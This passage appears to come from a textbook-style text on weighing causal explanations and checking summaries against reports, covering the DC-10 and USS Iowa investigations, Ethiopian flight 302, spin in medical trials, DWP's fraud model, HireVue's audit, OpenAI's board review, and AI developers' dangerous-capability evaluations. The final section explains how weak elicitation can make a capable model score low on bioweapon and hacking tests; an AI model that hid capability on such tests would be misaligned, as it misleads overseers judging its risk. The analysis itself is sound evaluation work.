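Ladkin and Loer go too far in calling the report inconsistent. They argue that the slat retraction was not one of the causes of the stall, because the aircraft remained controllable after the slats retracted. But the retraction passes the counterfactual test, since the left wing would not have stalled at 159 knots with its slats extended. The simulator tests show only that the retraction was not sufficient by itself. The official statement therefore fails the completeness test, although every cause it lists is real.

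The NTSB also came closer to naming the missing event than Ladkin and Loer's account suggests. It listed "the intolerance of prescribed operational procedures to this unique emergency" among the contributing factors, which they do not quote. A reader who already understands the accident can see that this refers to the prescribed speed. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a later account by the US aviation regulator, states plainly that the left wing stalled as the crew slowed to the required speed.

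The omission mattered because people quote the probable cause and seldom read the rest. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10, published questions and answers about the crash that largely followed the official statement. The company denied any problem with the slats and wrote that the backup in the stall warning system exceeded industry standards. Ladkin and Loer reply that if so, the standards were too low, because a competent crew had flown a controllable aircraft into a stall without any warning. The NTSB had itself recommended fully duplicated warnings for aircraft certified on the basis that pilots could control them with mismatched slats.

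### Comparing rival explanations

In Chicago, investigators knew what had happened and had to work out how the events were connected. Often investigators don't know which of several events took place, and they can't find out with the counterfactual test. In the next case, if the sailor, Hartwig, planted a bomb, it caused the explosion, but investigators still had to determine whether he planted one.

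Investigators then have to compare how well the rival explanations predict the evidence. They can use the same likelihood ratio as for the burnt toaster, but with a specific rival. They divide the probability of the evidence if explanation A is true by its probability if explanation B is true. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favours neither explanation, however well it fits A. The ratio depends on which rival is chosen as B. If a branch's till comes up short only when a certain clerk is working, this favours theft by the clerk over a software defect that strikes at random, but it hardly favours theft over the clerk misunderstanding the software.

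### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech of the centre 16-inch gun in Turret 2 of the battleship USS Iowa, killing 47 sailors. That September, the Navy announced that the gun's captain, Gunner's Mate Clayton Hartwig, who was among the dead, had most probably caused the explosion on purpose.

The Navy's case had several parts. Its engineers had tested for accidental causes, including friction, static electricity, unstable propellant and a faulty primer, and believed they had ruled them all out. They had found foreign material on the shell from the centre gun. The rammer, the machine that loads the bags into the gun, had pushed them about 21 inches too far and apparently stayed there, which suggested that someone had used it to set off a device. Hartwig, as gun captain, directed the loading.

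Investigators had also looked into his life. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy*, he had a $50,000 life insurance policy naming a shipmate as beneficiary, owned publications that reportedly explained how to make explosive devices, and had talked about dying in the line of duty. The FBI's "equivocal death analysis", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, cast further suspicion on him.

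The investigation was large and serious, and some outsiders found it persuasive. A review published by the U.S. Naval Institute called the technical report a "convincing account" of tests that proved "almost conclusively" what had not ignited the powder.

However, the Navy continued to blame Hartwig after changing its theory of the device. It first proposed an electronic timer. An FBI laboratory could not find evidence of one, and the Navy's final technical report, in October 1989, proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool. It was legitimate to replace the theory, but the Navy had offered the material on the shell as physical evidence of a timer. When that evidence failed, the Navy should have become less confident that there was a device.

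### An innocent explanation for the residue

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked Sandia National Laboratories to check the Navy's technical work. GAO's *Battleships* (1991) reports that Sandia could neither prove nor disprove that there had been a device. Sandia had already found calcium and chlorine, two of the supposed traces of one, in the turrets of other battleships.

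Better evidence became available in November 1990, when the shells from the turret's left and right guns, missing throughout the first investigation, were found. Neither gun had exploded. Sandia also opened grooves at the front of the copper band around the centre gun's shell. The explosion had driven that shell up the barrel and sealed the grooves, so nothing from the blast could have entered them. Sandia's final report, in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), compares the residues.

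| On the centre gun's shell | The Navy's explanation | What Sandia found |
|---|---|---|
| Steel wool fibres | Part of the device | The same kind of fibres lay in the sealed grooves and on the other two shells. They came from more than one pad. |
| Calcium and chlorine | Calcium hypochlorite | The other two shells carried similar amounts. |
| Glycols | Brake fluid | Break-Free, a liquid that crews used to maintain the guns, contains the same glycols. The Navy had used a lot of it to free the shell. |
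| A plastic fragment | The bag that held the device | A fibre from a cleaning brush could give the same chemical reading. The Navy had not documented that the fragment came from the band. |

For comparison, the Navy had fired test guns with and without a chemical device, and reported that only the device reproduced the residue. But a test gun is a poor substitute for a gun that has spent years at sea. The rival explanation was that the residue came from ordinary dirt in Turret 2, and that dirt could be examined on the other two shells.

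Most of the residue, then, was about as likely to be there without a device as with one, and some of it was evidence against a device. Sandia's modelling predicted that steel wool in the explosion would have melted, but the fibres on the shell still had sharp edges. The chemical devices that the Navy set off in test guns left almost no fibres on the band and much more chlorine than was found on the Iowa's shell.

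The Navy's best remaining evidence of a device was a single encrusted fibre with a high level of calcium. Only one of about 40 readings had shown this, and Sandia could not repeat that reading because the fibre was no longer available. Sandia concluded that there was no explicit physical evidence of a device, but did not claim to have shown that there was no device.

### The evidence about Hartwig

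Without the residue, the case against Hartwig depended heavily on his character. Poythress, Otto and colleagues, in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident*, write that the Navy had relied mainly on the FBI's analysis all along. The Naval Investigative Service had used that analysis to conclude that Hartwig was the type of person who could commit such an act and build the device.

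That conclusion is weak evidence that he did it. Talking about death, owning such books and having life insurance would point to him only if they were more common among men who blow up their own ships than among other young sailors. Nobody had figures for men who blow up their own ships, and life insurance must have been common among young sailors. Hartwig had taken out his policy more than two years before the explosion. Investigators who search the private lives of a whole gun crew are also likely to find something that looks sinister in hindsight. Guesses about why an AI agent behaved as it did carry the same risk.

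A committee of the House of Representatives asked psychologists and other experts to review the FBI's analysis. It received reports from 14 of them, and 11 criticized the FBI's conclusions. *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* (Otto, Poythress and colleagues, 1993) found that the experts varied considerably and agreed only on broad categories. It also noted that nobody had established the reliability or validity of psychological reconstructions of this kind. If experts given the same material reach different conclusions, any one expert's conclusion is weak evidence. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the House committee called the case against Hartwig "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that".

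The remaining evidence was a shipmate's statement, which he withdrew as soon as investigators asked him to sign it. The statement still appeared in later documents and testimony, with no mention that he had withdrawn it.

### Could the powder have ignited by accident?

The Navy's argument by elimination was sound only if its tests could reveal an accidental cause. Its engineers had concluded that ramming the powder bags too hard could not ignite them. But according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, they had tested this with bags of wooden pellets that had powder only at the ends.

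Sandia suspected the few extra pellets that workers ashore had laid on their sides in a top layer of each bag to bring it up to weight. If the rammer crushed the bags against the shell at speed, these pellets could break and shower hot particles onto the black powder in the next bag. On 24 May 1990, the bags exploded in the eighteenth of a series of drop tests with real powder. Later tests in a full-scale mock-up also produced explosions, and the Navy reopened its investigation.

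Sandia estimated a probability of 0.166 that five bags picked from the Iowa's stock would include a sensitive arrangement. If they did, it estimated a probability of 0.087 that ramming them at 14 feet a second, the speed used for shells, would set them off.

0.166 × 0.087 ≈ 0.0144, or about 1 in 70

With the statistical uncertainty, it could be as high as 1 in 16. This figure does not include a second sensitive arrangement that Sandia found, in which a single pellet had slipped to the rear of a bag.

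Admiral Frank Kelso, by then the head of the Navy, described the test ignition as a low-probability event. That is true, but sabotage is rare too, so the two probabilities have to be compared. Some invented figures show how the comparison could go either way. Suppose crews ram the bags too far at full speed once in 10,000 loadings. Accidental ignition would then occur once in 700,000 loadings. If successful sabotage occurs once in 10 million, an accident is about 14 times more probable. But if such ramming happens only once in a million loadings, sabotage is about 7 times more probable. Nobody knew the real figures, so the 1 in 70 could not show which was more likely.

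The two sides also disagreed about whether the rammer had been moving fast. The Navy relied on the position of the rammer's control lever after the explosion, which indicated a slow speed. Sandia replied that the blast could have moved the lever, and pointed instead to the car that brings powder up to the gun, which was still at the top. The car's operator normally started lowering it during the ram, and would have had 20 to 30 seconds to do so at low speed but might have had no time at high speed. The raised car is therefore more likely if the rammer was moving fast, though a distracted operator would also explain it. GAO added that this was the rammer operator's first live firing, and that someone had reported a problem with the gun just before the explosion.

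Sandia called a high-speed ram a possible cause, and did not claim more. Nobody could explain why the bags had gone in too far.

### The Navy withdraws its accusation

On 17 October 1991, Kelso announced that "the exact cause cannot be determined" and expressed regret to Hartwig's family. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991) quotes him as calling the original finding a "qualified opinion" that many people had taken as conclusive. He also said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig. That is a higher standard than the "preponderance of evidence" the Navy had claimed in 1989.

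Kelso still maintained that "no plausible accidental cause can be established". He was right if he meant that nobody had proved an accident. But an explanation can be plausible without being proved, and the Navy's own tests had set off powder in the way Sandia proposed.

He was more confident that the guns were safe, and by then two other battleships had fired 1,182 rounds in the Gulf without incident. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with an accident rate of up to about 1 in 400. It is even weaker evidence about the Iowa, because the danger Sandia had found arises only when a crew rams the bags too far, and the Navy had improved its loading procedures before the war.

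### Flight 302: the broken sensor

In the Iowa case, one organisation eventually changed its conclusion, but the agencies that investigated the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still disagree. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

Just after take-off, the left sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air jumped to a reading of about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. Boeing had equipped the MAX with software called MCAS, which lowered the nose if this angle became too steep and relied on one sensor at a time. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew stopped it by cutting power to the motor that tilts the tail, but then could not raise the nose by tilting the tail by hand with the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

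Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded in its final report, published in December 2022, that the most probable cause was MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by the false reading. In published comments, the NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American, agreed about MCAS but disputed other conclusions. So did the BEA, the French agency that had read out the flight recorders. The NTSB also complained that the Ethiopian report linked to an outdated version of its comments.

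The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to electrical defects dating from the aircraft's manufacture, citing intermittent electrical and flight control faults in the four months since its delivery. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow.

The recorders also showed that the sensor's heater failed at about the same time. This does little to distinguish the explanations, since an impact that tore off the vane would break the heater's circuit, and an electrical fault could also disable the heater. The sudden jump in the reading is more useful, because losing the vane would probably cause it, whereas a single electrical fault would have to affect both the heater and the circuit that measures the angle. The earlier faults favour the Ethiopian explanation only to the extent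 that they involved the same wiring.

The Ethiopian investigators had no physical trace of a bird to confirm the NTSB's account. How much this counts against a bird strike depends on how likely a search was to find such a trace. On balance the evidence favours an impact, though it doesn't show what struck the sensor. MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way whatever caused it, so the Ethiopian conclusion about MCAS doesn't depend on which account is right.

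### Flight 302: the crew

The NTSB proposed adding that the crew did not adequately use the electric trim switches, which could have countered MCAS, and failed to manage engine thrust. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the high speed made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. The BEA thought the report paid too little attention to how the crew had worked together before MCAS first activated.

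The Ethiopian investigators held that Boeing had not prepared pilots for this emergency. Boeing had originally left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and an alert meant to signal that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft. The crew had to diagnose the fault close to the ground, during several simultaneous warnings, some of them false.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the aircraft was recoverable. If no crew could have saved it, the crew's actions fail the counterfactual test and don't belong among the causes. The Ethiopian report described the MCAS activation as unrecoverable. That is too strong as a general claim, because a Lion Air crew faced the same malfunction in October 2018 and landed safely. But that crew had help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and a different crew crashed the same aircraft the next day, so recovery was far from assured.

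The crew's actions therefore probably belong in a complete causal account, as the DC-10 pilots' speed did. Listing them doesn't mean the pilots were to blame, and the Ethiopian authority still has a good reason to put MCAS first, because Boeing could design for the fact that pilots under pressure will sometimes respond badly and sensors will sometimes break. Before the MAX returned to service, regulators required Boeing to make MCAS compare the two sensors.

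## Summaries that claim more than the report shows

Anyone who read the NTSB's full report on the Chicago crash could learn how the pilots' speed contributed, but most people saw only the probable cause. People who rely on a summary, a press statement or a certificate also see only part of a report's findings, and the writer can overstate a careful conclusion when shortening the report.

### Comparing a summary with the body

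Suppose a fire engineer inspects the alarms in 12 of a landlord's 40 blocks of flats. She writes that the alarms probably meet the current standard, except in two blocks where the backup batteries are dead. The landlord announces that "an independent inspection confirms our homes are safe". He has widened the scope from alarms to everything that makes a home safe, raised the certainty from "probably" to "confirms", and extended the result from 12 blocks to all 40. He has also left out the dead batteries.

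A reader can catch the first three changes by looking in the body for the passage that supports each sentence of the summary. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reader has to list the main results in the body and look for each one in the summary. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission matters if the missing result would change what someone does. A tenant in one of the two blocks, for example, would want to know about the batteries.

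A summary can overstate a report by changing only a word or two, as when the Post Office dropped "so far" from Second Sight's sentence about Horizon. Certificates are harder to check because they may contain little besides the conclusion. The declaration that the Brumadinho dam was stable told readers little unless they could also see the safety factor of 1.09 behind it.

### How often medical researchers do this

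Medical researchers have counted how often published papers overstate their results. Most of these counts cover randomized trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance. Those running a trial name a primary outcome in advance, the main result they will judge the treatment by, and usually measure several secondary outcomes too. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. If the primary outcome isn't significant, the trial hasn't shown that the treatment works, but it hasn't shown that the treatment is useless either.

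Researchers whose primary outcome is nonsignificant may be tempted to write about a secondary outcome instead. This is risky because a useless treatment with ten independent secondary outcomes has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of a significant result on at least one of them. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (2025), a study of allergy and immunology trials, defines "spin" as reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits despite a nonsignificant primary outcome, or that distracts readers from inconclusive results.

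Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published the first systematic count of spin in 2010. Of the 205 randomized trials they examined, all published in December 2006, 72 had primary outcomes that were not significant. They found spin in 49 of those 72 abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%), according to *“Spin” in wound care research*. They graded a third of the abstracts' conclusions as high in spin, as *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* notes. They listed ignorance, unconscious bias and intent to deceive as possible reasons for the spin.

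This result is also easy to overstate, because the 68% applies to trials that missed their primary outcome, not to medical trials in general. The 49 abstracts are 24% of the 205, and nobody checked for spin in the 133 trials that did not miss their primary outcome.

Later counts in other fields vary widely. A 2019 review of 93 heart trials, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in the conclusions of 48% of abstracts and 54% of main texts. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found it in 40 of 51 abstracts, or 78%. The discussion in *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022) gives a rate of 33% for abstracts, but the results list 22 with spin and 37 without, which is 37%. Reviewers can disagree about where fair emphasis ends and spin begins, which may explain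 some of the variation.

Among acupuncture trials with nonsignificant results, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (2019) found spin in the abstract conclusions of 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 never registered. Publicly registering a trial's primary outcome before it starts should make spin easier to notice, but with so few trials, chance could easily produce that difference.

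### Industry ties

A financial interest could widen the gap between results and conclusions. Yank and colleagues (2007) tested this on 124 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) of blood pressure drugs. Forty-nine of the meta-analyses had financial ties to a single drug company. The researchers rated separately whether each meta-analysis's results favoured the drug and whether its conclusions did.

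Ties to one company were not significantly associated with favourable results, but the odds of a favourable conclusion were about four times as high with such ties (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). Rating results and conclusions separately was a good design because it tested whether companies had simply paid for studies of better drugs, in which case the results should have been more favourable too.

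Other evidence is weaker. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (2008) found that 4 of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservations, compared with 4 of 18 others, a difference that could well be due to chance. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* (2023) found that 17 of the 21 meta-analyses whose authors had industry funding reached favourable conclusions. That number alone can't show overstatement, because some of those conclusions may have been justified.

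### Whether spin misleads clinicians

Boutron and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 300 clinicians read an abstract from a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Half read the published version, which contained spin, and half read a version rewritten to remove it. The clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), according to the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017).

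So spin misled these experienced readers on average, but the effect was modest and could be close to zero. They also rated the trials with spin as 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem and were still swayed. The review prints the interval for this difference as −1.13 to 0.05, but the upper limit must be −0.05, because the interval should be centered on −0.59. The trial measured opinions of a treatment, not decisions to prescribe it. Only 2 of the 35 studies in the review examined readers' interpretation.

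### The benefit-fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment. DWP uses a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk and refers high-risk ones to staff, who decide whether to pay.

In its annual report in 2024, DWP said that its fairness analysis of the model did not present "any immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers". DWP did not publish the analysis. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* and later obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law.

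Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes details of the analysis that the annual report left out. DWP had found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it analysed (age, disability, marital status and nationality). It had not analysed race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but reported no immediate concerns about those either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone.

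DWP published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. Officials wrote in the executive summary that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. The statistics were in an annex. In the table below, a value of 1 means that the two groups were equally likely to have a request referred, or to have a referral turn out correct. DWP counted a referral as correct if staff then refused the advance.

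| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treated a result as good if both ratios pointed the same way. The youngest group met this standard because the model referred them more often and was right more often. The group aged 55 to 65 did not. In the body of the report, DWP acknowledged that for some ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. The executive summary mentions the retraining and some "measured inconsistencies", but doesn't name any group or give any ratio.

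DWP's test can also pass a bad result. Couples passed because both of their ratios are below 1, yet the model referred them almost as often as single claimants and was far less often right. What matters to an honest claimant is the chance of a wrong referral. Let *R* be the referral ratio, *C* the ratio for correct referrals, and *c* the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. Then

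relative chance of a wrong referral = *R* × (1 − *C* × *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

If *c* were 50% (an invented figure), couples would be about 1.5 times as likely as single claimants to have a request wrongly referred. People aged 55 to 65 would be about 4 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals. If *c* were 20%, couples and single claimants would be about equally likely, but the ratios would still be 3.1 for age and 2.3 for nationality.

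The nationality result can be read more favourably, because staff refused referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals about equally often. Many statisticians would accept this equal accuracy as one form of fairness, but more non-UK nationals still face a check they didn't deserve.

DWP's best defence is that "minimal concerns" was a judgement about harm, and that the harm is small. A person makes every decision, without seeing a risk score or knowing that the model made the referral. Claimants whose requests are referred and then approved wait a median of one extra day, and those refused can apply again. The model also finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random check would.

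These are good reasons to think that most wrongly referred claimants lose little, though a median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. These reasons also don't cover honest claimants whom staff refused by mistake, because DWP's figures count those refusals as correct referrals. The claim about discrimination goes even further beyond the evidence, because age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act that DWP could measure. Too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions for it to measure the others.

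The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, has since accepted DWP's assurances. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and concluded that the EU citizens it protects are not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can use other details that correlate with nationality. DWP's own figures show more referrals for non-UK nationals as a whole. DWP also showed the IMA classified data, which may support the conclusion, but outsiders can't check it.

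DWP's critics have overstated the evidence too. Public Law Project wrote in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* that the model had discriminated against people with disabilities. But a disparity isn't proof of discrimination, and Computer Weekly reported that the redactions hid whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly referred. In the 2025 figures, people who reported an illness were about a third as likely as others to have a request referred, although a reported illness is not the same as a legal disability.

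### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and score job candidates by video. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its algorithms for bias. In a press release the following January, HireVue (2021) said the audit had concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, which the company called "a representative use case".

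The auditors did write the quoted words, but on the first page of ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), they warned that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". They had looked only at pre-built assessments, which score general qualities such as adaptability, and not at the custom assessments HireVue builds to predict things like a candidate's future sales. They also wrote that the case they examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", which contradicts the press release.

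Other limits appear further into the report, and the press release mentions none of them. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which doesn't show that people with high scores do the job well. It also accepted HireVue's word on which improvements the company had made. For example, the software had been setting aside very short answers, such as "I don't know", for a person to score, and minority candidates gave these answers more often. HireVue said the software now scored them itself.

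In a Fast Company article reposted in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticised the announcement. He argued that the audit had not covered the products that had drawn the most criticism, which analysed faces or predicted performance at work. He could not quote the report because HireVue let people download it only if they agreed not to share it. He also wrote that the audit made clear that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination, but ORCAA's eight-page report mentions no such proposal.

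HireVue's defence, reported in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), was that it had made the report available and that its press release had specified the scenario ORCAA examined. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case. She said this case had "substantial overlap with the assessments most HireVue candidates go through".

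She may be right about the overlap, since HireVue knows its own business better than its auditors do. But that was HireVue's opinion, and the press release put it in a sentence about what O'Neil's team had audited, so readers would naturally take it as the team's finding. HireVue could also have argued that ORCAA encouraged it to pick a challenging case, so passing it is some evidence about easier ones. That would be reasonable for other pre-built assessments, but custom ones predict different things from different data.

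ORCAA could have made its finding harder to overstate. HireVue quoted the first of the audit's main findings, which refers simply to "the assessments". If the auditors had written "the pre-built assessments we examined for early-career hiring", HireVue could not have quoted the finding in full without including its scope.

### A conclusion without its report

Readers could at least compare HireVue's announcement with the audit. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him. According to OpenAI (2023), a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then selected the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

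WilmerHale finished its investigation in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary but not the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board led to his removal, and that the directors acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It also found that they acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor announced that the current board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were "the right leaders for OpenAI".

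An outsider can see that the endorsement doesn't follow from the findings alone. If Altman's conduct did not *mandate* removal, the old board did not have to dismiss him, but it may still have had good reason to. Choosing the right leader also requires a judgement about the alternatives and OpenAI's future, which the summary leaves out. Directors are entitled to make that judgement, but it is not an investigative finding.

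An outsider can also check how much each finding establishes. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This establishes what the directors' reasons were, but not whether Altman had been candid. The firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list omits statements to the board, which the directors had complained about. The finding also rules out safety concerns only as a reason for the dismissal, and people may still have had them.

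Comparing different accounts of the same review can also help. Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale had found that the old board "acted in good faith", which is a claim about the directors' motives. The published summary says only that the board acted within its broad discretion, which concerns their legal powers. Taylor may have been quoting accurately from the full report, but only someone who has read it could tell.

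Outsiders can't test whether WilmerHale's evidence supports its findings. They don't know which allegations the lawyers examined, what the witnesses said, or which documents supported or contradicted Altman. They can't even tell whether the committee summarized the findings fairly. The count of 30,000 documents shows that the firm did a lot of work, but not whether the documents supported its findings.

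Boards often have legitimate reasons to keep such reports private, including protecting witnesses and preserving legal privilege. OpenAI could still have published a list of the allegations, with WilmerHale's conclusion on each and the kind of evidence behind it. The list would have shown whether the lawyers reached a conclusion on the claim that Altman misled the board, and on what basis, without identifying witnesses.

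## From AI test results to a claim of low risk

OpenAI published only a summary of the review of its chief executive, but it publishes long reports on its AI models, as do Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These reports, also called system cards, describe capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. The developers usually conclude that the model is safe enough to release. The reports include at least some of the results, so readers can check whether that conclusion follows from them.

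### The argument in four premises

Developers seldom set out the argument in full, but it usually needs four premises:

1. The test measures the dangerous capability, or a skill that the capability requires.
2. The developer tested the model at its best.
3. The model scored below a stated threshold.
4. A model that scores below the threshold poses an acceptable risk.

The first premise is easiest to defend when nobody could do the harm without the skill being tested. Someone who can't explain basic laboratory methods can't guide a novice through them, so a model that fails a test of basic methods probably isn't dangerous as a laboratory guide. If the model passes, the developer learns much less, because guiding a novice takes other skills too, and the model may lack them. Such a test stops being useful once models score near the top, at which point testers call it saturated.

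The second premise concerns elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The third needs a threshold that the developer chose before seeing the score, just as an engineer should choose a dam's required safety factor before calculating the actual one. The fourth depends on facts outside the test, such as who might misuse the model, what else they would need, and which safeguards would stop them.

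### Scores without thresholds

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices. In June 2025 he reviewed the three developers' reports. His *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) argues that the reports usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety.

One of Stein-Perlman's examples is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI set its threshold for high risk at giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so, which implies that o3 was still below the threshold. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not explain how it had reached its conclusion from these results,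 or what results would have changed it.

The scores don't show that o3 was dangerous. A model can outscore experts on written questions about failed experiments, and a novice who follows its advice may still fail in the lab. OpenAI could have argued this, but that would have meant its tests were too easy to rule out the danger, so it would have needed other evidence for its claim.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". That could be true of a model that helps with some of the stages some of the time, and such a model could still make an attack more likely. DeepMind mentioned open-ended testing by people trying to misuse the model, but it reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

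Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman complains that it mostly didn't explain them. He calls two of them absurd, including the one for a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeats the trial's figures. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points), and those who had the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points). Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only group's score, which is 70%.

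Sonnet 4 was clearly below the 2.8 threshold, so the third premise holds for it. Opus 4 was also below the threshold, but by less than the margin of error, and Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The fourth premise is the weak one for Sonnet 4. Anthropic would have to explain why a model that raised people's scores from 25% to 65% would still be acceptable. It could say that the score for a written plan doesn't measure the chance that the plan would succeed, and it reported that everyone in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors. But that doesn't explain why the threshold should be 2.8 rather than 1.5 or 4.

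The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level Capture the Flag challenges, exercises in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what share would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them.

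Anthropic reasoned better about another group of hacking exercises, writing that a model without the skills they test is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. This is the warrant for treating failure as a sign of safety, and because Anthropic stated it, a security expert can dispute it. DeepMind gave no thresholds for hacking, but Stein-Perlman accepts that its scores were low enough to suggest there was no danger.

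### Testing a model at its best

Testers can get a low score from a capable model by withholding tools it needs, or by letting it give up early or present its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix these problems after release, so the score underestimates what the model will do for them and is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Stein-Perlman gives three examples of how much this can matter.

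| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first test and METR the second |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated Meta's tests with better elicitation |
| DeepMind's only test of AI research skill | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |

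The RE-Bench scores are relevant to Anthropic's conclusion that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On the same part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, only 0.03 above its predecessor. METR's set-up had raised the predecessor's score by 0.30. If it had helped Sonnet 3.7 as much, the newer model would have scored about 0.54.

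Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects that worse elicitation caused the gap but says there may be a good reason for it. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because Anthropic didn't say how much of the gap came from infrastructure.

Meta's model did lack dangerous hacking skills, according to Stein-Perlman, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its evidence didn't support it, as with the investigator who blamed a fire on an old toaster and happened to be right.

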